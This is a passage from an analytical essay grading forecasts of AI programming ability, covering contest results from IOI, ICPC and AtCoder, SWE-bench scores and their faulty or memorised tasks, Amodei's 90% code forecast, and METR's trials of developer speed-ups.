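| o1-ioi, with the full method for choosing programs | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

GPT-4o is an ordinary language model and the rest are reasoning models. OpenAI made o1-ioi by training o1 further on programming, and engineers designed an elaborate procedure for choosing among its programs. o3 scored 510 points higher than o1-ioi without that procedure. It had learned to check its own work. When it could not easily tell whether a fast program was right, it often wrote a slow but simple one, ran both on small cases and compared the outputs.

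The simulation favored the models by letting them make ten submissions per problem against the full set of tests, whereas human contestants see only preliminary test results during the contest. Codeforces awards extra points for speed, and OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts. Scoring o3 on its real speed on a large computing cluster would have given it a higher rating.

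The percentiles are less reliable than the ratings. OpenAI put a rating of 2214 at the 98th percentile, while NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) puts 2212 at the 99.4th, presumably because the two companies compared their models with different groups of users.

OpenAI's problem-by-problem results also show that the problems o3 found hard were not always the ones people find hard. Codeforces rates each problem's difficulty, and o3 solved one rated 2900 in 690 of its 1,162 attempts. On another rated only 2000, just one attempt was correct, and o3 failed to select it. An overall rating averages over these strengths and weaknesses, so it predicts o3's result on a particular problem less well than it would predict a person's.

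OpenAI estimated that o3 would rank among the top 200 active users. The best humans remained much stronger, solving over 85% of the problems in the contests they entered. Under the rating formula, o3 would have had about a 1% chance of beating someone with tourist's rating of 3503. Steinhardt wrote that a score of 80% on APPS would "exceed all but the very best humans". If so, AI had roughly reached that level of skill by early 2025, about two years before the median forecast date.

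### Altman's forecast for 2025

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a bolder prediction in early 2025, at an event that 21CTO's *OpenAI’s Secret Internal Model Rivals Top Programmers* places at the University of Tokyo. The forum post *We’re doing this new project called Stargate which has about 100 times* quotes him as saying that OpenAI's first reasoning model ranked about millionth among the world's competitive programmers, a later one was in the top 10,000, and o3 was 175th. He said an internal model by then ranked around 50th, and "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year".

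His date was defensible if the ranks are right. OpenAI had announced o3 in December, so its best rank had improved from 175th to 50th, a factor of 3.5, in a couple of months. Three more improvements of that size would take a model from 50th to first, perhaps by late summer. But ranks don't measure differences in skill, which weakens this extrapolation. The 50th best programmer may be only slightly better than the 175th and still far behind the first.

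Altman also qualified what the rank would mean. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO says merging LLM scaling and reasoning may bring new scientific* reports that he said the latest model could program unbelievably well but was not so good at inventing totally new algorithms.

### The contests of 2025

OpenAI had already entered a model, o1-ioi, in one major contest under official conditions, the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The IOI is a yearly programming contest for school students, with six problems worth 100 points each and up to 50 submissions per problem. Each problem has subtasks, so a slow or incomplete program can earn part of the marks. The model had the same ten hours as the students and submitted its programs through a portal hosted by a member of the IOI's technical committee. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile and below the roughly 360 points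 required for gold.

The system's main difficulty was choosing which programs to submit. It wrote 10,000 for each subtask, and when OpenAI later let it submit 10,000 per problem instead of 50, its score rose to 362, just enough for gold. Submitting 50 programs at random would have scored 156. OpenAI then tested o3 on the same problems with the limit of 50, and it scored 395.64.

That retrospective result seems to have settled a Metaculus question, qumeric's (2022) *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*. The question resolved to 3 February 2025, the month of OpenAI's paper, while the crowd had forecast 28 November 2025. Mantic's *Will an AI win a gold medal*, a copy of a prediction market with the same rules, explains that a late attempt could count if the problems came from the latest olympiad and were absent from the training data. Even if the rules had required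 a live performance, the crowd's date would have been over three months too late, because OpenAI reached gold level at the IOI in August 2025.

At the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI entered an online track for AI systems under the same time limit and submission cap as the students. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, the system came sixth overall, behind five of the 330 students. The company used a group of general-purpose models and didn't train any of them specifically for the contest.

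The World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) took place a few weeks later. Teams of three university students share one computer and have five hours to solve 12 problems. There is no partial credit, and each wrong submission on a problem the team eventually solves adds 20 minutes to its time. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. The best university team solved 11 (Willison, 2025), and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, enough for gold, after starting ten minutes late.

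OpenAI's models could run code but had no internet access. GPT-5, which was already publicly available, solved 11 of the problems, and an experimental model solved the hardest on its ninth submission. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge criticized OpenAI for giving few specifics and noted that the experimental model chose from an unknown number of programs written by GPT-5. The score itself is easier to trust because a program has to pass hidden tests and the ICPC published its own page about OpenAI's run.

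People did better at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo that summer. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites 12 of the world's best programmers to each of two divisions. In the heuristic division, contestants spent ten hours improving their solutions to one open-ended task. An internal OpenAI model, running without human help, led for much of the day but finished second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to compete in the other division, where problems have exact answers.

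Altman's forecast therefore came true only on a generous reading. OpenAI's system beat every team at the ICPC, but the contestants there are students, and five school students had beaten it at the IOI. During the next AtCoder finals, in mid-2026, Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion who works on reasoning at OpenAI, said that the company's system could not have solved most of that contest's problems six months earlier, around the turn of the year. So the system was probably not the best competitive programmer in the world at that time.

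Altman attached no probability to "maybe". If it meant between 30% and 50%, and the answer is no, his Brier score is between 0.09 and 0.25, with 0.5 to 1 bit of surprise. If a generous reading counts the forecast as correct, the score is between 0.25 and 0.49. Retellings made the forecast firmer. 21CTO, for example, wrote that Altman expected the model to become number one. If that meant 80%, a miss would score 0.64, with 2.3 bits of surprise.

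*Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (RyanBeck, 2024) drew 489 forecasters, who put the chance at 0.8%. No AI won, so the forecast scored well, with a surprisal of only about 0.01 bits. Anyone equally pessimistic about the 2025 contests would have been badly wrong.

### The contests of 2026

OpenAI returned to the AtCoder finals, which it sponsored, for an exhibition match in 2026 and won both divisions. The organisers had chosen a heuristic task they thought would favour people, but Dębiak said the system had "completely demolished" the humans and guessed that they would have needed at least a few more days to match its score.

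The exact-answer division, which AtCoder calls the algorithm division, lasted seven hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. The system had no internet access. Minaiev described it as one model, comparable to GPT-5.6, with a little extra software for using more computing power on a problem.

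The win took hours, whereas the system had typically solved everything within an hour on earlier contests. After two hours it had made several failed attempts at problems D and E, which Minaiev considered significantly harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. It solved D after about three hours and E later still. Dębiak observed that the AI used to either find a solution quickly or get nowhere, and that this had changed.

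Difficulty again differed between people and machines. No human solved C or E, but the system solved C quickly. It was stuck on D for three hours, although at least one human solved it.

NVIDIA gave the fullest account of any contest system at the 2026 IOI in Tashkent. Its model, Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, scored 535.4 points out of 600. People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) reports that Xu Qiwen of China won the human contest with 498.27 points. The cutoff for gold was 361.12. Ficek and colleagues believe that no AI had previously outscored the best student on an IOI problem set.

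The system worked in five rounds on each problem:

1. In each of the first four rounds it wrote 200 programs, discarded those that did not compile, and grouped the rest by similarity.
2. It submitted one program from each of ten groups, so that the ten differed as much as possible.
3. It used the scores on each subtask, together with three of its earlier programs, to guide the next round.
4. In the last round it wrote 1,000 programs, ran them on test cases it had devised itself, and submitted the ten that seemed best.

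This adds up to 50 submissions per problem, the students' limit, chosen from as many as 1,800 programs. If each program took about 84,000 tokens of reasoning, as on the 2025 problems, the system generated about 900 million tokens over the two five-hour sessions. It ran on up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. To get more attempts, the team stored the model's numbers at lower precision, which made it 3.7 times as fast but lowered its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%.

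NVIDIA used the contest's submission platform and had the problems before their public release, which rules out contamination. But its run was unofficial, and nobody from the IOI supervised it. The system's lead over Xu is also less secure than it looks from a single score. In five later runs with a more standard version of the method, the system averaged 521.7 points, and its lowest score, 495.0, was below Xu's.

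The table sets these results side by side. OpenAI's entry at the 2024 IOI gives the starting point.

| Contest | AI result | Human comparison | Time | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024 | OpenAI: 213 of 600 | Gold at about 360 | 10 hours | 50 per problem |
| AtCoder heuristic, 2025 | OpenAI: 2nd | Dębiak 1st | 10 hours | – |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI: 6th | 5 of 330 students ahead | 5 hours a day | 50 per problem |
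| ICPC 2025 | OpenAI: 12 of 12 | Best team 11 | 5 hours | 9 on the hardest problem |
| ICPC 2025 | Google: 10 of 12 | Best team 11 | 5 hours | – |
| AtCoder heuristic, 2026 | OpenAI: 1st | All finalists behind | 2 days | – |
| AtCoder algorithm, 2026 | OpenAI: 8,300 points | Best human 4,300 | 7 hours | Several on the hardest problems |
| IOI 2026 | NVIDIA: 535.4 of 600 | Best student 498.27 | 10 hours | 50 per problem |

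Ficek and colleagues describe their result as a comparison of whole systems under the same time and submission limits, but not with equal resources. That description also fits the other wins. A student has one brain and one computer, while an AI system can work on every problem at once. Contest programming reached a superhuman level in mid-2026, well before 2030, if "superhuman" means that a system beats the best person in the time allowed. The evidence is much weaker if the system must also use a similar number of attempts.

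The computing needed is falling, though. *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, which activates only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, scored 439.28 on the 2025 IOI problems, a point above the gold threshold, and solved 10 of the 12 ICPC problems. These results came after the contests, and NVIDIA published them in March 2026.

### Exact answers and best attempts

An exact problem has a right answer, which a program must find quickly for every hidden test. A heuristic problem is more like planning routes for a fleet of delivery vans through thousands of addresses. Any plan that reaches every address is acceptable, but a shorter total distance scores better. Nobody knows the shortest possible distance, and contestants can keep improving their programs until time runs out.

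In 2025 OpenAI nearly won AtCoder's heuristic division, when it could not yet compete in the division for exact problems. One plausible reason is that a heuristic program's score rises with each small improvement, so a machine can try many changes and keep the ones that help, whereas a program for an exact problem may fail every test until its author has the central idea.

NVIDIA's experiments support this explanation, at least for contests that give partial marks. On the 2025 IOI, where the system received its score on each subtask, the general version of NVIDIA's larger model rose from 344 points after one round to 502 after five. On the ICPC, where it received only a pass or fail for each program, the same model rose from an average of 9.0 problems solved to 9.6 and then stopped improving. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a pass or fail gives the model too little information.

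Heuristic contests are also better than algorithmic ones for comparing systems that already beat everyone. OpenAI scored 12 out of 12 at the ICPC and five out of five at AtCoder, so a much stronger system would get the same result unless the organisers also counted time. A heuristic contest has no such ceiling. It is also closer to ordinary engineering, where a program can nearly always be made faster or cheaper to run. But the organisers still supply a complete statement of the task and an automatic score, which programmers rarely have when they repair software that other people wrote.

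## Forecasts of scores on SWE-bench, a test of software repair

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in October 2023, tests whether models can fix reported faults in existing code, a common part of programmers' work. Steinhardt made no forecast for it because his post came out a few months earlier, but announcements of new models soon routinely included SWE-bench scores. Two sets of forecasts for 2025, from the AI Digest survey and the AI 2027 scenario, were too high.

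### How one task runs

The tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Users of a program report bugs or request features there in posts called issues, and contributors respond with proposed changes called pull requests. SWE-bench uses issues that contributors to 12 open-source Python projects have already resolved. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the procedure:

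1. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code (its repository) as it stood before the fix.
2. It looks through the files and edits them.
3. The benchmark's software runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set failed before the human fix and passed after it, so it checks whether the model has solved the problem. The second set passed both before and after, so it checks whether the model has broken anything else.
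4. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

In one task, a user of the algebra package SymPy reports that the function kernS crashes on the input (2*x)/(x-1). The hidden test runs kernS on that input and checks the result, so any working fix passes.

Other tasks in the original benchmark were close to impossible. In one, a user of the machine-learning package scikit-learn reported that a function ignored a setting called "copy". The hidden test required a warning that the setting was obsolete, in the exact words that the project's contributors had agreed on in a later discussion that the model could not see.

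OpenAI and the benchmark's creators therefore asked 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI then selected 500 of the remaining tasks, including as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour, and chose the others at random. It released this set as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. The best score for its model GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the new set was fairer as well as easier.

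### Models and scaffolds

A language model can't open a file or run a test by itself, so developers connect it to software, called a scaffold, that gives it tools and returns the results. At first, scores depended heavily on the scaffold. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one.

The best score on Verified was 55% late in 2024 and rose to 71.7% when OpenAI announced o3 that December. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a rise from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. In April, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives the latest leading score, 97.0% (485 of the 500 tasks) for Claude Opus 5 on 1 September 2026.

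These figures come from different scaffolds and sometimes from different sets of tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on only 477 tasks, and scores rose significantly when Epoch upgraded its own scaffold in February 2026. For this reason, SWE-bench keeps a separate "Bash Only" ranking in which every model works through a plain command line. Willison reports a top score of 76.8% on that ranking in early 2026, about four points below the best published score.

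Vals AI, a company that tests models, also ran nearly all of these models on the same minimal command-line scaffold, so its results show how much the models themselves improved. The last three columns group the tasks by how long reviewers thought an experienced engineer would need.

| Model | All tasks | Under 15 minutes | 15 minutes to 1 hour | 1 to 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 73% | 48% | 14% |
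| GPT-5 | 69.0% | 84% | 65% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | 88% | 75% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 93% | 88% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 98% | 97% | 90% |

With the scaffold held fixed, Claude Opus 5 solved 28 points more than GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about a year earlier. Better scaffolds therefore can't explain the recent rise, though they did much of the work in 2023 and 2024. The largest gains were on the longest tasks, where the success rate went from 26% to 90%. (Only three tasks should take more than four hours, too few to be informative.)

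More elaborate scaffolds did not help in Vals AI's tests. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.8% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product, and GPT-5.5 scored 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex, against 82.6% on the minimal scaffold. But both products spent less than half as much per task, so the models may have done less work. Scaffolds made more difference on a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that Codex raised GPT-5's score by about 25 points over a plain command line but GPT-5.4's by only four, so newer models seem to need less help from scaffolds.

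### The survey forecast for the end of 2025

The median forecast in the AI Digest survey for the best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 88%, and the actual best score was 80.9%.

The median forecast was a gain of about 16 points over o3's 71.7%, but the actual gain was 9.2 points. Expecting rapid progress made the forecast only a little more accurate, since it missed by 7.1 points and a forecast of no change after o3 would have missed by 9.2. Some respondents had started from the older figure of 55%, because AI Digest did not update the reference scores until several weeks after the survey opened. Starting from the older figure should have lowered the median, which was still too high.

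In the explanations that Epoch AI read, some respondents thought that repairing code suited reasoning models especially well. Others pointed out that companies were working hard to raise this score, which Anthropic often put first in its announcements and which some people were employed to improve. A third argument was that scores on past benchmarks tended to climb quickly to the ceiling once they started to rise steeply. Respondents who accepted this argument predicted a score near 90%, where they expected faulty tasks to stop further progress.

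Epoch AI thought all these arguments were broadly right and was puzzled that the score had not come closer to 90%. It doubted that faulty tasks had kept scores at about 80%, because it estimated that only 5% to 10% of tasks were faulty. In its own tests, 87% of the problems had been solved at least once by at least one model. Models may still have fallen short on some problems, or the forecast may have missed by chance. Epoch AI advised forecasters not to change their views much because of the miss.

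That advice looks sound in hindsight. Claude Mythos Preview passed 88% in April 2026, so the forecast was at most about four months early.

### The forecast in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025, describes how AI might develop before and after the arrival of a superhuman coder. It predicts in a footnote that coding agents (models that carry out programming tasks on their own) would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025. By July, a forum post titled *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) had suggested a slower "AI 2030" version if readers agreed that the timeline was too aggressive.

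The AI Futures Project later assessed its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It had predicted a gain of 13 points from a starting score of 72%, but it takes Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% as the result, a gain of 2.5 points, or about a fifth of the prediction. The project calls this progress "surprisingly slow". Across all its measurable predictions, it estimates that progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

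The grade depends on whether to count scores from methods that run several attempts in parallel and choose among them, which the footnote left open. Claude Sonnet 4 had reached 80.2% with such a method by the summer of 2025. If that score counts, the gain was about eight points, or 63% of the prediction, which is close to the authors' overall figure. The authors deserve credit for choosing the stricter reading, but it makes SWE-bench look like more of an exception than it may have been.

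The timing of the assessment also mattered. The grades came out in February 2026, after six months in which the best score had risen by only six points. The score then rose by 13 points in about two months, passing the predicted 85% eight or nine months late. That is a real error in a scenario that covers only a few years, but a much smaller one than progress at a fifth of the predicted pace would suggest.

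### Faulty tests and remembered fixes

Epoch AI based its estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks are faulty on a study of failures. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found 85 tasks that none of the five best systems of the time had solved. They examined 40 of these and judged 14 to be faulty. If the same rate held for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark was faulty. Including tasks that only one or two systems had solved, at the same rate, raised the estimate to 10%.

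OpenAI later examined 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. They found serious problems in 82 of the tasks (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark. One hidden test, for the code checker Pylint, imports a function called get_annotation. The issue never mentions that name, so a model can fix the problem correctly and still fail because it gave its function a different name. In other cases, the original pull request had fixed several issues and the tests covered all of them, but the model was given only one.

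A model that solved every sound task and none of those 82 would score about 84%. The best score was 81% when OpenAI published its audit, so faulty tasks may have been limiting scores, despite Epoch AI's doubts. But Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in total, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had judged extremely difficult or impossible.

Some of the reviewers may have been too strict, and a strong model can often guess from the surrounding code what a project's developers would have called a function. Another possible explanation, which reflects less well on the models, is contamination. The projects are public and popular, and Willison counts 231 tasks from the web framework Django alone. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, so there have been many chances for the fixes to enter the models' training data.

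OpenAI found direct evidence that models had seen some of the tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the issue did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini reproduced one Django problem and its fix, a corrected rule for valid usernames, from the task's ID alone.

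Anthropic tested how much such memories contributed to Claude Mythos Preview's score. Another Claude model compared each solution with the human fix and estimated the probability that the solution came from memory. Anthropic then removed every task on which it suspected any tested model's solution of coming from memory, and scored the models again. On the three versions of SWE-bench it checked, a strict filter removed 8% to 15% of the tasks and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. Most of the original 13-point lead on Verified therefore remained.

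Anthropic was checking its own model, and this kind of filter mainly detects copied code and comments. It could easily miss a model that writes new code but has memorised one required name, as GPT-5.2 had. Anthropic also acknowledges that its results are consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks. Contamination probably added several points to 2026 scores, but it is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because Mythos Preview also improved on internal tests that had never been in any training data.

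### Would maintainers accept the changes?

Maintainers of open-source projects review each pull request and decide whether to merge it into the main code, and they may reject a change that passes every test. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes an experiment in which four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

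Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore counted 68% as full marks, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower than under the automatic tests, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

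Some of the rejected changes had bad style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the reported problem, faults that the tests had missed. For 27 issues, maintainers also reviewed changes that had failed the tests, and they found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI deliberately chose the tasks that were hardest for o3, whereas METR's sample was small and more ordinary.

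METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what models can do. A human contributor normally gets comments and revises the work, while each model had a single attempt and no feedback. The reviewers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use, and they may have recognised some of the human fixes. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but this evidence disappeared when it looked only at the best models of their time.

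The newest model in METR's experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR has not repeated the experiment with 2026 models. If half of the passing changes were still unacceptable, a model that scored 97% would produce a mergeable fix for about half of the tasks. The true share is probably higher now, because the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

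METR (2025) found a similar result in an earlier experiment on 18 real tasks from two large projects. The AI agents often wrote code that worked but was not usable as it stood, because of poor formatting, missing tests or low general quality.

### The harder successors

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified in February 2026 and urged other developers to stop too. Anthropic kept reporting them, along with its checks for memorisation. Vals AI has since retired the benchmark because scores are close to the maximum, and Epoch AI now labels it "flawed".

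Several successors to SWE-bench keep the same format but use harder tasks. Anthropic's results from April 2026 include scores for two models on four versions of the test.

| Version | What differs | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | Python only | 80.8% | 93.9% |
| Multilingual | Nine programming languages | 77.8% | 87.3% |
| Pro | Larger changes across several files | 53.4% | 77.8% |
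| Multimodal | Issues with screenshots or design sketches | 27.1% | 59% |

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a new audit had found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some had tests that were too strict, and others had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete change could pass. A model that passed only working tasks could score no more than about 70%, so part of the 80.3% must come from broken ones.

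Scores are much lower when solutions must do more than pass the tests. In July 2026, Snorkel AI (2026) reported results for Senior SWE-Bench, which also grades code quality and counts only solutions judged "tasteful". Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place with 34.7%, although Claude Opus 5 solves almost every task on Verified. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their marking, and taste is harder to judge consistently than a test result, but the low score fits what METR's maintainers found.

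ProgramBench gives the model no source code to start from. The model receives a program's documentation and a compiled copy, which people can't easily read, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. It has no internet access and can't use tools that turn the compiled program back into source code. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 could pass more than 60% of the hidden tests across 166 such tasks. A team of five copies reached 60% about three times as fast as a single copy and finished almost eight points higher. These scores are shares of tests passed, so incomplete programs can contribute to them.

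### What a score near the ceiling supports

In June 2025, before any model had come close, Brand and Denain wrote that a score near the ceiling would be strong evidence that models could fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects without help. Models have since reached that level, and the evidence on contamination weakens the conclusion only slightly. But the repairs are modest, and reviewers thought an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of them within an hour. Bug fixes make up 87% of the tasks, and the human fix for a typical task of 15 minutes to an hour changed only 14 lines.

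Task selection also removed much of what makes programming hard. Reviewers discarded issues with vague descriptions, and every remaining task had tests for checking whether a fix worked. In an ordinary job, a programmer often has to find out what a customer wants, choose between several reasonable designs, or work in private code that no model was trained on. A score of 97% is little evidence of how well a model would do these things.

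The 97% score also can't be compared directly with a human score, because nobody has measured how many of the 500 tasks a professional would solve under the same conditions. OpenAI expected that a typical engineer would not solve all of them. Speed is easier to compare. Claude Opus 5 averaged less than ten minutes and $1.29 per task, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96.4% at about four minutes and ten cents per task. METR timed engineers on four tasks that reviewers had estimated would take under 15 minutes, and the engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

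By the professional standard, AI was superhuman in speed and cost at small, well-described repairs by September 2026, and its repairs probably worked at least as often as those of professionals. It is still unclear whether AI was also better at writing code that other programmers would want to maintain. The Senior SWE-Bench results suggest that even the best models of mid-2026 often did not write such code.

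## Forecasts that AI would do programmers' work

Fixing reported bugs is only part of a programmer's job, and forecasters who considered the whole job predicted different things. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted the share of code that AI would write. AI 2027 gave a date for a system better than the best engineer, and Steinhardt described how people and models would divide research work.

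### Amodei's forecast of 90%

In a public interview on 10 March 2025, Amodei said that we were not far from a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He said that AI might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). The first deadline therefore fell between 10 June and 10 September 2025, and the second on 10 March 2026.

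He still expected programmers to specify what a program should do, decide on its overall design, make it work with other people's code and judge whether it was secure. He thought AI would make programmers more productive as long as it was bad at those tasks, but that it would eventually take them over too. He forecast who would write the code but gave no date for the end of programming as a job.

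Amodei's forecast became stronger when others repeated it, as did Altman's about contest programming. Fortune (2025) reported that AI would soon write 90% of "all the code produced", and a photo caption said it would write all code within a year, omitting Amodei's "may". He had said only "the code", which could mean the code at his own company, at similar companies, or everywhere.

The best evidence is about Anthropic. In late 2025, AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by Redwood Research, judged that the forecast had not come true, though the situation was complicated. AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed to the company's projects, and a larger share of throwaway scripts. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu's summary of an Anthropic report, Claude had written more than 80% of the company's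 production code by June 2026.

The true share was probably higher by then. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. If they still wrote as much by hand as before, AI wrote the other seven-eighths, or 87.5%, and its share was larger if they wrote less. Anthropic therefore probably reached about 90% by the middle of 2026, roughly nine months after the deadline.

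The forecast was much further off for the industry as a whole. In a 2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, 47% of developers used AI tools daily. Even if AI wrote all of those developers' code and none of the others', they would have had to produce ten times as much code per person as the others for AI's share to reach 90%. Even Google, which builds its own coding models, put the AI-generated share of its new code at only 50% in 2026.

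One could also count the changes a project accepts instead of lines of code, because a long file of generated tests adds hundreds of lines, while a fix for a serious security hole may add one. No laboratory seems to have published AI's share of accepted changes. If AI wrote 90% of the proposed changes, and reviewers accepted all the human ones but only half of AI's, about the rate METR found with open-source maintainers, AI would have written 45 out of every 55 accepted changes, or 82%.

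| Reading of "90 percent of the code" | By September 2025 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of production code at Anthropic | Probably a majority, but below 90% | Over 80% by June, probably near 90% |
| Accepted changes | Probably less than the share of lines | No published figure |
| New code at Google | – | 50% |
| The whole industry | Far below 90% | Probably still well below 90% |

Amodei attached no probability to either date. If "I think" meant 70%, the first forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49 and 1.7 bits of surprise on every reading in the table. He worded the second more cautiously. If "may" meant between 30% and 50%, it gets a Brier score between 0.09 and 0.25 and between 0.5 and 1 bit of surprise. In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. A nine-month miss fits within that margin, but the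 margin is far too wide to support a forecast with a three-month window.

Even a correct forecast of the share of code written by AI would not have shown how much AI speeds up programmers, which matters more. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's staff reported speed-ups of only 20% to 40% at a time when AI was already writing much of their code. A model can produce code easily, but a programmer may spend the typing time saved on reading and correcting it.

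### Did AI make programmers faster?

METR tested this with a randomised trial in the first half of 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, split the larger ones so that every task would take an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools, such as the code editor Cursor Pro, on each of the 246 tasks. Because the same developers worked under both conditions, differences in skill between them could not easily distort the comparison.

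The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. Before the trial, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, since METR's confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%. METR also measured it in developers who were working on code they knew very well, with the tools of early 2025. The gap between how fast the developers thought they were and how fast they actually were is harder to dismiss, and it makes surveys of AI users much weaker evidence.

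METR repeated the trial with newer tools and found it much harder to run. Developers who benefited most from AI were reluctant to join a study that would forbid it on some of their tasks. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. In the raw results, which METR (2026) reported in February, returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. METR thought AI probably helped more than it had a year earlier, but called the data very weak evidence of how much.

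The follow-up probably underestimates the gain from AI, because the missing developers are the ones who gain most. It therefore suggests that the slowdown had disappeared by early 2026, but does not show how large the gain was.

METR also tried methods that needed fewer resources. In one exploratory analysis, METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the time people actually spent. But people choose which tasks to give to an agent, and they would never have done some of those tasks by hand, so the overall gain in useful work must be smaller than these time savings.

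METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about how AI had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected this to reach 2.5 times in March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects this is because they had its earlier trial in mind.

The table converts the trial results into speeds, where 1 means no change. The Anthropic figures come from the company's staff. The survey of technical workers asked about value, which can rise even if speed doesn't.

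| Evidence | Period | Method | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | Early 2025 | Random assignment | 0.84 |
| Follow-up, new recruits | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Random assignment, biased sample | 1.04 |
| Follow-up, returning developers | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Random assignment, biased sample | 1.22 |
| Seven METR staff | January 2026 | AI estimate of time saved | 1.5 to 13 |
| Technical workers | March 2026 | Self-report of value | 2 |
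| Anthropic staff | April 2026 | Self-report | 4 |
| Anthropic staff, with internal models | Autumn 2026 | Informal self-report | About 12 |

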